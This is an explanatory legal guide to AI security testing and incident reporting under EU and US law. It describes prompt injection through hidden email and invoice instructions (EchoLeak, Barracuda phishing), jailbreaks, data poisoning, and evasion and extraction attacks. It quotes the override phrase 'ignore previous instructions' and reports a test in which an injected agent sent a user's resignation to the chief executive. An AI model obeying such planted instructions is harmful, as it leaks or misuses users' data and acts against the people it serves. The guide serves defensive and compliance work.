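# Security testing and vulnerability reporting for AI systems: what the law requires

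## Security flaws in AI systems and the legal duties they can trigger

AI systems have the usual weaknesses of software, such as weak passwords, unpatched servers and insecure third-party code. They also have weaknesses that come from the way models learn from data, which attackers can use to make a system misbehave or to extract secrets from it. No single statute covers all of AI security. Legislators wrote many of the rules that now apply for ordinary software or for companies that hold personal data, and began to add statutes on AI security only in the 2020s. Together, these laws can require a company to test its system for flaws, report them to an authority, warn the people affected and repair what it can. Which duties apply depends on what has happened, the company's role and how the system reaches its users.

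### Vulnerability, exploit and incident

An AI assistant that summarises a person's inbox and can send mail might run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A stranger could send that person an email containing an invisible instruction for the assistant to forward the last month's correspondence to an outside address.

The assistant cannot reliably distinguish its owner's wishes from the stranger's text. This is a vulnerability, a weakness that someone could exploit to break the system's security, whether or not anyone has done so. The crafted email is the exploit, the means of using that weakness. If the assistant forwards the correspondence, that is a security incident, an event that actually harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. In this case it harms confidentiality. If the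 hidden line made the assistant falsify its summary, it would harm integrity, and if it made the assistant useless to its owner, it would harm availability.

An AI system can have a serious vulnerability and a working exploit without a known incident, as a flaw called EchoLeak showed in 2025. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how a single crafted email let an outsider without a login take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gave the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft had already repaired it, customers had nothing to install, and there was no evidence of malicious use.

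Real attackers have since used the method. In October 2026 the security firm Barracuda described phishing emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). The recipient got a password-protected attachment, and the assistant got hidden instructions that could make it present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The emails are evidence of an attempt, but they don't show whether any assistant complied. That matters in law because some duties start when an attacker exploits a flaw and others only when harm follows.

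### The main attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogues attacks on AI. Five kinds of attack matter most for the law.

The attack on the email assistant is called prompt injection. An attacker plants text in material a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. The text can be in a web page, a CV or an invoice. In one of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained an instruction for the summarising AI to add a fake priority task that changed a supplier's payment details. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and note that the victim is often the system's own user.

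A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, and people disagree about whether a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability at all.

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the model misbehaves. Developers gather much of that data from the open web, sometimes using published lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their contents. A poisoned model can behave normally until a trigger word appears in its input.

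An evasion attack changes a model's input, not the model itself. Small changes to an image have made vision systems misread stop signs as speed limit signs and have caused self-driving cars to swerve into the oncoming lane.

In an extraction attack, an attacker sends a model many queries and may recover pieces of its training data, which can include personal records, or work out details of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to inputs. An attacker can also break into a server and copy the weights, which is a conventional computer intrusion.

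### Why one patch rarely closes the flaw

Prompt injection is usually compared with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is misleading because a language model receives its instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text and only predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to rank some text above other text, mark outside material, or filter for suspicious phrases. Each of these makes a successful attack less likely but does not rule one out. A filter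 that blocks "ignore previous instructions", for example, cannot catch every other way of wording that instruction.

The difficulty goes beyond prompt injection. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues find no such proofs for widely used machine-learning methods. Engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

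Security is therefore measured by how often attacks succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results for 1,130 planted attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within fifteen, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. For the most robust model from any other company, the rate within fifteen attempts was 16.5%. The rates for Opus 5 are low, but email costs little to send in bulk. If the single-attempt rate carried over to a mass mailing, which it may not, a message that reached a million such assistants would work on about 2,000 of them.

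It is unclear how far the success rate of prompt injection attacks can fall. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Half a year later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent had failed in all 129 test scenarios. That result depended on two layers of protective software around the model, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the success rate was 3.7%. These results are better than pessimists in 2025 had reason to expect, but they cover only the attacks that testers tried. They don't provide the guarantee that a database gets from keeping commands separate from data.

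New versions don't always resist attacks better than earlier ones, and the results can depend on the test. Without the protective software, Opus 5 did worse in the browser test than Anthropic's earlier Sonnet 5, at 0.93%. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists weaker resistance to prompt injection among the regressions in Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the 1,130 planted attacks.

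This makes a legal duty to repair awkward to apply. Microsoft could block the specific attack path EchoLeak used, which combined several bypasses, including one around the company's own injection filter. But the model could still treat data as instructions, which was the underlying weakness. If a regulator asked whether the vendor had fixed the flaw, it could fairly answer yes for the attack path and no for the weakness.

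A vendor can make attacks rarer and limit the damage. OpenAI trains an automated attacker against its own browser agent and retrains the agent on the attacks that succeed. In one test, the attacker planted an email, and when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. David C puts more weight on limits outside the model and recommends that, while a model handles text from some party, it have no more privileges than that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to send mail. On this view, a language model may be the wrong choice where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

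### Four duties, and the separate matter of permission

The duty to test arises first, since it can bind a company before anything has gone wrong. Much of this testing is red teaming, or attacking a system as an adversary would. For the email assistant, that means sending it hostile messages before customers do, and probably again after each new version, since the rates change.

A company may have a duty to report to an authority, a duty to notify the people affected, or both. The authority may be a cybersecurity agency, a data-protection regulator or a body set up for AI. Depending on the law, the duty to report may cover flaws that attackers are already using, any incident, or only incidents above some threshold of harm. The deadline often starts when the company learns of the flaw or incident. The people to notify may include customers who need to switch off a feature or correspondents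 whose letters have leaked.

The duty to fix a flaw does not depend on an incident. If a vendor's own tester finds the hidden-text flaw in March, the vendor may have to fix it that month, even though nobody has exploited it and there may be nothing to report yet. If an attacker uses the flaw in May, the reporting duties can begin, and notification duties may also apply if personal data has leaked.

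A vendor's duty to test its AI system does not give outsiders the right to test it. A researcher who sends a crafted email to someone else's AI assistant may commit a computer crime, and one who attacks only their own account may still breach the terms of service. Many researchers practise coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it before making it public. In return, some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers who keep to stated conditions. The promise binds the company, but a prosecutor may still bring charges.

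### Who owes the duties, and for what

The EU's AI Act places its duties mainly on providers, who develop AI systems and place them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, places duties on manufacturers. An outside researcher is none of these and generally has no duty to look for flaws.

One company can hold several roles. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) gives the example of recruiting software that ranks job applicants, which falls under both acts, so its maker is both provider and manufacturer. One system can also involve several companies. The email assistant, for example, may involve a developer that trained the model, a software firm that built the assistant on it and an employer that gave it to staff. A flaw in the model affects every application that uses it, and the software firm adds further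 risks when it connects the model to an inbox. The company that must report a flaw may therefore be unable to fix it. Roles also depend on corporate structure. For example, Anthropic names an Irish subsidiary as the provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area.

Whether the user receives a product or uses a service also affects how a flaw can be fixed. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own machines, so it could repair EchoLeak for every customer at once. Such an operator can also usually see attacks in its logs. Software on a customer's computer stays vulnerable until the customer installs the update. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can retrain it to remove its refusals. The legal distinction between products and services does not match the technical one exactly, because the Cyber Resilience Act counts some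 remote processing as part of a product.

### Statutes, guidance, standards and codes

A statute is binding, and enforceable by authorities or courts, only from the date it applies. Jugel's 2025 presentation for the European Commission's AI Office, *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, gave August 2026 as the start date for the rules on high-risk AI, meaning systems in uses or products that the AI Act lists as needing strict safeguards. Legislators have since postponed those rules.

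Official guidance explains or recommends. NIST, for example, states that its catalogue of attacks is voluntary and creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence. Technical standards, which are specifications agreed by standards bodies, are also voluntary in themselves. One example is TS 104 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI from the European body ETSI. A harmonised standard has more force. Once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, the law presumes that anyone who follows it complies with the legal requirements it covers. A voluntary code binds only those who sign it, if it binds anyone. But a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may consider any of these documents, and companies often treat them together. Anthropic, for example, uses one compliance framework for both a Californian statute and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

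The main laws, by year of adoption, are:

- 1986: the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act
- 2016: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its first Network and Information Security Directive
- 2021: China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products
- 2022: the EU's second Network and Information Security Directive (NIS 2)
- 2023: the US Securities and Exchange Commission's cybersecurity disclosure rules
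- 2024: the EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act
- 2025: California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act
- 2026: the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI

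## 2016 to 2023: European data-protection and network-security law reaches AI services

European law imposed security duties on AI services before the EU had any statute on AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, applies to AI services that handle personal data. The second Network and Information Security Directive (NIS 2) and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) both date from December 2022. NIS 2 covers companies based on their sector and size, and DORA covers banks and other financial firms.

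The GDPR has applied directly since May 2018 and DORA since January 2025. NIS 2 is a directive, so it binds companies only through national laws. Governments had until October 2024 to pass those laws, and the following month the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline.

### Security, testing and notice under the GDPR

The GDPR puts most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Some fall on the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. An employer that gives its staff an email assistant is usually the controller for the personal data in their inboxes, with the firm that runs the assistant as its processor. A chatbot company is the controller for its customers' account data and usually for the personal data it trains its models on. A developer that only supplies a model for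 others to run may be neither controller nor processor for the data they use it to process.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. Its examples include encryption, the ability to restore data after a failure, and a process for regularly testing whether the measures work. The testing example is the closest the GDPR comes to requiring red teaming. The article doesn't specify how or how often to test, so a company has to decide based on its own risks. If an assistant reads emails from strangers, a regulator could reasonably expect its operator to test for prompt injection, which is now well documented.

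In December 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a leak alone does not prove that security measures were inadequate under Article 32 of the GDPR. But the controller has to prove that they were adequate. Test records are valuable evidence for AI systems because some attacks will succeed whatever the developer does. A company that measured how often prompt injection succeeded, and limited what the assistant could do, could cite both in its defence.

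Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller that becomes aware of a personal-data breach must tell the data-protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The controller can send the details in stages, and it must keep a record even of breaches it does not report. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The Commission has proposed a single channel for such reports, but the proposal is not yet law.

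Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected too, without undue delay, but only if the breach is likely to create a high risk for them. The controller need not tell them if the data were encrypted or if it has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it may make a public announcement instead.

A vulnerability alone does not require either notice. Microsoft had no breach to report because there was no sign that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, but it had a duty to secure and test the system throughout.

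### When an attack on a model is a data breach

The GDPR defines a personal-data breach as a breach of security that leads, even by accident, to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. An emptied inbox clearly meets this definition. The definition is harder to apply to a model, because a model contains weights rather than a table of names, and a developer may argue that it holds no personal data to disclose.

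The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose members include the national authorities, addressed that argument at the Irish authority's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a trained model is not always anonymous. Information about people in the training data can remain "absorbed" in the weights, in a form that differs from the original records but still lets someone recover the information. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, both the likelihood of extracting their data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are insignificant. The assessment covers all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who were never meant to have access.

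Authorities decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can reach. A model tuned on recordings of a person to imitate that person's voice is not anonymous. For other models, the EDPB lists attacks that a developer might test against, including membership inference, regurgitation of training data and reconstruction of records from the model. It says that passing a test is evidence of resistance to that attack only. A developer whose documents do not convince the authority may have broken the GDPR's accountability rule, which requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance. DLA Piper (2026) reports that France's authority goes further and holds that anyone who trains a model on personal data must analyse the risk of re-identification, whatever the result.

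The Irish authority asked about anonymity, the legal basis for training and the effects of unlawful training. It did not ask when an attack on a model becomes a breach that the controller must notify. Answering that requires applying the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach to each kind of attack, and the answers are less certain than the test for anonymity.

Someone might extract memorised training data by questioning a chatbot until it prints a stranger's home address exactly as it appeared in that data. The model evidently held personal data, and the address has reached someone with no right to it, but it is less clear whether this was a breach of *security*. The case is strong if the attacker got around a control that the company had installed to prevent such answers. If an ordinary question was enough, the defence that no security measure failed, and that the real mistake was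 to train on the address, seems weak because the definition includes accidental disclosure and Article 32 requires protection against it. The company has a better argument that no notice is required if anyone can still find the address on the open web, since the disclosure may not create enough new risk.

Membership inference reveals less, because the attacker already has a person's record and only tries to find out whether it was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. The answer hardly matters for a model trained on millions of web pages, but if the model was trained on the patients of an HIV clinic, confirming that someone's record was included amounts to a diagnosis. The result is only a probability, but the EDPB's view is that inferred information can be personal data even when it is inaccurate. These attacks are hard to detect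 in practice because the queries can look like anyone else's, and the 72-hour notification period runs from when the controller becomes aware of a breach. A researcher's email may start this period, and even then the controller has to work out whether the researcher has found a vulnerability or evidence that someone has used it.

Stolen weights are a simpler case. The opinion tells authorities to consider direct access to a model as well as queries. If the model is not anonymous, copying its weights without permission is unauthorised access to personal data, even though the weights are only numbers. Filters on the chatbot's answers do not protect that data, because the thief does not need the chatbot. A developer that claims its model is anonymous is therefore claiming, in effect, that the theft of its weights would not be a personal-data breach.

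These doubts do not apply when chats leak between users. The company stores the conversations as ordinary records, and if one customer can read another's, confidentiality has failed. The best-known European case on breach notification by an AI company began with such a leak.

### Italy's case over the ChatGPT leak of March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a user told OpenAI that ChatGPT was behaving oddly. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data-protection authority, traces the problem to errors in a few lines of code. OpenAI's systems spread prompts and answers over many queues, and the errors duplicated some of that traffic and added it to other users' queues. The language model was not at fault, and no attacker was involved. For nine hours, some users could see other users' chats or account details. The exposed data could include names, email addresses,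 and the last four digits and expiry date of a payment card. The fault affected 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during those hours, 440 of them in Italy.

OpenAI fixed the code the same day. On 23 March, within the 72-hour deadline, it notified the Irish authority and included a count of affected users by country. The next day it published an account of the incident and wrote to everyone who might be affected. OpenAI considered the risk low and described the letters as voluntary. The Garante's charges had treated them as an admission that the risk was high. If other authorities reasoned that way, companies would have a reason to tell their users less.

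OpenAI and the Garante disagreed about which authorities OpenAI had to notify. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company with its main or only EU establishment in one country answers mainly to that country's authority for processing that affects several countries. OpenAI was about to open an Irish subsidiary and assumed that the Irish authority would pass the information on. But it founded the subsidiary on 24 March, a day after sending the notice. The Garante held that the one-stop shop did not yet apply and that OpenAI should have notified the authority of every country whose residents were affected, including Italy. On this reading, an AI company with users across Europe and no office there may have to notify some thirty authorities within three days.

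The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. Most of the fine was unrelated to the leak. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) attributes €9 million to unlawful processing. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) reports that the authority treated two other violations separately: the missed notification and OpenAI's failure to carry out an earlier information campaign as ordered. These would account for the remaining €6 million.

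In March 2025 a Rome court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante had no power to make it. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, nine months before the Garante decided. The court held that the Irish authority was responsible for the Italian case from that date.

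The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by that date, and had sent Ireland only those it considered continuing. Both sides relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which pending proceedings move when a company gains an EU establishment. The opinion describes the problem as arising "mainly" with continuing violations. The Tribunale di Roma took "mainly" to imply that proceedings over finished violations could move too. It also objected that the Garante's approach would require a judge to examine the violations to determine which authority could examine them.

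The decision is void, but the court did not rule on OpenAI's separate challenge to the notification finding, so it neither upheld nor rejected the Garante's reading of Article 33. That reading is still sensible for a company to follow, because nothing in the judgment suggests that notifying one authority is enough when a company has no EU establishment.

It is doubtful that anyone will now rule on the leak. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged violations. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape*, reply that the court explained how Italy lost its power but not how Ireland could gain power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. A dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in parallel because it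 has no EU establishment, and Christakis and Monga argue that it could end every pending case by opening one shortly before the first fine. Their objection is especially strong on notification, because Ireland received its notice on time and it is hard to see what failure the Irish authority would punish. Soon after the ruling, the Cross-Border Data Forum noted that the Garante could still appeal.

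### Which AI companies fall under NIS 2

The GDPR protects personal data, whoever holds it. NIS 2 protects services on which the economy depends. It applies to listed types of organisation, including energy suppliers, hospitals, banks, public administrations, cloud and data-centre providers, search engines and makers of machinery. An organisation on the list is generally covered if it has at least 50 staff, or its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. A few types, such as providers of public telecoms networks, are covered at any size.

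"AI developer" is not on the list, so whether the directive covers a company depends on how it delivers its model. A company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access over the internet probably provides a cloud computing service. The directive defines this as on-demand, remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources, and its preamble includes software offered as a service. The company could object that its customers receive answers and do not administer any computing resources, but the same could be said of much online software that the preamble clearly covers. A chatbot that searches the web might also count as a search engine. A firm that installs and runs AI systems for business customers may be a managed service provider, which is also on the list.

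A company that only offers a model for download fits none of these, because it publishes the weights for others to run and provides no continuing service. It might still count as a research organisation, since NIS 2 covers bodies whose main goal is applied research for commercial use, but this description suits a laboratory better than a company that mostly sells products. A start-up with 30 employees and modest revenue usually falls outside NIS 2 however it delivers its model, even if hospitals depend on it. The Cyber Resilience Act may fill part of this gap because, as Taylor Wessing points out, it regulates products rather than companies or sectors.

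NIS 2 can apply to an organisation that uses a model even if it does not apply to the model's developer. A large hospital that runs a downloaded model to sort X-rays, for example, must meet its duties for all the systems it uses to provide care, including the model. If the model has a flaw, the hospital has to manage the risk, although it may know little about how the developer trained it.

### Risk management, disclosure and incident reports

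Article 21 of NIS 2 requires covered organisations to manage risks to their systems with proportionate measures. These must include, among others, incident handling, backups, access control, staff training, and procedures to assess whether the measures work. Particularly relevant to AI is the requirement for security in buying, developing and maintaining systems, which expressly includes handling and disclosing vulnerabilities. Organisations must also secure their supply chains, which is equally relevant to AI, and consider each direct supplier's weaknesses and the quality of its products. The hospital should therefore ask its AI vendor what testing it has done, and can write the answer into the contract. Some of the directive's requirements thus indirectly affect developers that it does not cover.

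A Commission regulation of October 2024 sets more detailed rules for cloud providers, search engines and some other digital businesses, which must have a policy for security testing and procedures for handling vulnerabilities and applying patches. The regulation does not mention prompt injection or any other attack specific to AI. A provider could satisfy an auditor with conventional penetration tests unless its own risk assessment showed that it also needed to test attacks on the model.

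Article 12 deals with flaws that outsiders find. Each country must designate one of its computer security incident response teams, or CSIRTs, as coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. As a go-between, the coordinator finds and contacts the companies affected, helps the person reporting the flaw, and negotiates when to publish. The person reporting can ask to remain anonymous. A coordinator could be useful when many firms have built products on a flawed model, since the researcher may not know who they are. But Article 12 does not oblige anyone to report flaws, give the coordinator power to order a repair, or give researchers immunity from prosecution.

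The duty to report incidents is in Article 23 and covers only *significant* ones. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to the service or financial loss to the organisation, or if it has caused or could cause considerable damage to others. The reports go to the national CSIRT or another competent authority in stages:

- within 24 hours of becoming aware, an early warning, which states whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected
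- within 72 hours of becoming aware, a notification with a first assessment of severity and impact
- within a month of that notification, a final report on the likely cause and the remedies, or a progress report if the incident is still going on

Where appropriate, the organisation must also tell the customers whose service the incident is likely to affect.

The regulation of October 2024 sets thresholds for when an incident at a digital business is significant. For a cloud provider, a complete outage of more than 30 minutes is significant. A suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality or integrity of data connected with the service is also significant, regardless of the number of victims. Read literally, this would cover a single planted email that made a hosted assistant send out one customer's correspondence. The provider would have to give an early warning within a day,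 even if the employer, as controller, later concluded that the risk to people was too low to notify under the GDPR. A jailbreak that only produced forbidden text would usually not qualify, because the service would still be running and nobody's data would have leaked.

### A bank's AI tools under DORA

For banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies, DORA replaces the risk-management and reporting rules of NIS 2 with stricter ones. It covers a financial firm's digital systems in general, so it applies to a program that screens payments for fraud whether the program uses a neural network or a list of fixed rules. How DORA treats a program depends on whether it supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. Fraud screening for live payments probably supports such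 a function, while a chatbot that explains mortgage terms probably does not.

A bank must record all its digital incidents and report the major ones to its financial supervisor. Broadly, an incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves a successful malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss or passes at least two other thresholds. These include affecting more than 10% of the clients who use the service and costing more than €100,000. For example, an attacker could feed the fraud model false examples until it lets certain payments through. The bank may at first see only a rise in losses and may take weeks to trace them to poisoned data. It must send a first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within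 a month of the intermediate one. If the incident affects clients' financial interests, the bank must also tell those clients.

DORA is also more specific than the GDPR or NIS 2 about testing. At least once a year, all but the smallest firms must test the systems that support critical or important functions, with methods such as vulnerability scans, code reviews and penetration tests. Firms that supervisors select, generally the larger ones, must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, a form of officially supervised red teaming, at least every three years. Specialists first study which criminals or states are likely to attack the firm and how they work. Testers then imitate those methods against the firm's live systems for at least twelve weeks, without telling the staff who defend them. Afterwards the testers and defenders review the attacks together, and the firm draws up a plan to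 fix what the testers found.

Testers would attack an AI tool if it supported a critical function within the scope of the test and the study of likely attackers identified it as a target, but no rule requires them to attack AI tools as such. For example, if an assistant reads invoices and prepares payments, the testers could plant instructions for it in an invoice. Criminals have begun to use this method, so leaving it out of the test would be hard to justify.

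Many banks will rent such an assistant from an AI company, and testers who attack it may disrupt the vendor's other customers. DORA allows for this with pooled tests, in which the vendor hires an outside tester and several financial firms take part under the direction of one of them. The bank remains responsible for compliance, and if the service supports a critical function, the bank's contract must require the vendor to cooperate in the testing. European supervisors can also oversee the most important technology suppliers directly. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. DORA affects a specialist AI developer that isn't on the list mainly through the contracts its banking customers ask it to sign.

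## United States security and disclosure law that applied before any AI statute

The United States has no federal counterpart to the GDPR or NIS 2, and no general statute requires a company to test its AI system for security flaws or report any it finds. Older laws still apply to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against careless security and false claims, the states require notice when certain kinds of personal data leak, and listed companies must tell investors about serious incidents. Explicit duties to test or repair exist mainly in sectors such as New York finance and medical devices.

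### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. In 2015, in a case against the hotel group Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that poor data security can be an unfair practice.

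In a 2023 case, the FTC alleged that Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, used videos to train algorithms without consent, and neglected basic defences against stolen or guessed passwords. Hackers got into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers. To settle the case, Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million, set up a security programme, and delete the models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. An AI company that trains on badly protected or wrongly obtained data can therefore be required to delete its model as well as pay money.

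The FTC's 2024 case against Evolv concerned the company's claim that the AI in scanners it sold to schools could detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed some weapons and raised alarms over school supplies. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. A vendor would risk a similar case if it advertised its email assistant as immune to prompt injection when its own tests showed that some attacks worked. Because the ban on deception poses less risk to vendors that make no claims about prompt injection, it gives companies a reason to publish little about their test results.

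Section 5 is a weak basis for a duty to test. It does not list required measures, and in 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against the laboratory LabMD because the order required "reasonable" security without defining it. The FTC has since written more detailed orders, but each binds only the company it names. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, only for breaking an order. Its priorities also change with its leadership. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews, after concluding that its complaint did not meet the Act's requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation.

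### State breach-notification laws

California passed the first state breach notification law in 2002, and every state now has one. These laws require a company to tell residents when an unauthorised person has obtained certain personal data about them, and many also require a report to the state's attorney general. California and New York now require companies to tell residents within 30 days.

State breach laws usually protect only listed types of data, while the GDPR protects any information about an identifiable person. The lists typically cover a person's name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or a bank or card number with the code needed to use it. Many states have added medical data, biometric data and online account passwords. If an attacker's email makes an AI assistant forward a month of correspondence, the duty to notify depends on what those emails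 contain. A payslip with a Social Security number would probably trigger it, but an account of someone's divorce would not.

Most state definitions would probably not cover the partial card details exposed in the ChatGPT leak of March 2023. They also would not cover most of the chats, however intimate, unless the chats contained information that the definitions list.

It is less clear whether the theft of model weights counts as a breach of personal information. California amended its general privacy act in 2024 to state that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. But the state's breach-notification law defines personal information more narrowly. A developer could argue that a thief who copies a model's numerical weights has not acquired anyone's name and Social Security number, though that argument would be weak if the thief could get the model to output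 them.

Some states also require companies to protect the listed data. New York's SHIELD Act of 2019 requires reasonable safeguards and gives regular testing of key controls as an example. California lets residents sue for fixed damages when inadequate security leads to the theft of certain unencrypted data. These duties don't apply to an AI system that holds none of the listed data, even if the system is badly insecure.

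### Material incidents at listed companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its cybersecurity disclosure rule in July 2023 to inform investors. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after detecting the incident. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to the rule from a filings-data vendor, notes that discovery, decision and filing can be days or weeks apart. The SEC can allow later disclosure if the Attorney General finds that disclosing the incident would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

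Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court set that test in 1976, and there is no dollar threshold. Jenner & Block's *The SEC's Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* says that materiality is still unsettled for cyber incidents and that the SEC's cases have not emphasised the classic quantitative markers. A company that considers an incident immaterial, or has not yet decided whether it is material, can disclose it under a different item of Form 8-K. The law firm Loeb & Loeb reports that in May 2024 a senior SEC official recommended Item 8.01 for this, so that investors would not mistake such incidents for material ones.

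According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the bank holding company CB Financial Services made the first Item 1.05 filing prompted by unauthorised use of an AI tool. Confidential customer information had been entered into a tool the bank had not approved. The bank judged the exposure material even though nobody had broken into its systems.

No comparable precedent settles when the theft of a model would be material. Theft of the weights would probably be material for a company whose value rests mainly on one secret model, since a competitor could run the copy without paying for the research. This seems true even though the company would still have the model, its service would still work and its next quarter's sales might not change, because share prices also reflect later years. For a conglomerate that earns little from its model, the same theft might be immaterial. If a company had already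 published the weights, the copy would have almost no value to a thief.

When someone manipulates a model, the first question is whether a "cybersecurity incident" has occurred. The SEC defines one as an unauthorised occurrence on or conducted through a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. This includes systems the company uses but does not own, so a bank can have an incident on a rented model. An attacker who breaks in and alters the bank's fraud-detection model clearly causes an incident. If the attacker instead poisons a public website that the bank later uses for training, the attacker never enters the bank's systems, but the corrupted model ends up there. The bank might reasonably treat that as an incident too, and whether it was material would then depend on the losses, the customers affected and the damage to the bank's reputation.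 A jailbreak that produces an embarrassing answer will rarely be both an incident and material.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate Form 8-K item for AI incidents. Its examples of what could be material include systematic model failures, major outages and loss of access to an essential model from another company. Many of these would fall outside Item 1.05 because they involve no unauthorised act.

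The SEC rule also requires companies to describe their management of cyber risk every year, but it does not require any particular test. Item 1.05 does not require a company to publish technical details that would hinder its response. The SEC's best-known attempt to punish a company for misdescribing its security was its case against the software firm SolarWinds. Vaquill AI notes that the case had been dismissed by November 2025 and that the SEC cannot bring the same claims again. Law360's *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks* reports that in October 2026 the agency announced plans to scrutinise financial firms' use of AI and their protection against cyberattacks.

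### New York's rules for financial firms

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) regulates banks, insurers and other firms that it licenses. It adopted its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, in 2017 and strengthened it in 2023. Part 500 is much closer to a testing duty than anything in Section 5 or the SEC rule. At least once a year, a firm must have qualified testers try to break into its systems from inside and outside. It must also scan for vulnerabilities at intervals based on its own risk assessment and promptly after any material change, and review by hand the systems that the scans do not cover. It must fix vulnerabilities in good time, starting with the riskiest. Firms below certain size limits are exempt from these testing rules.

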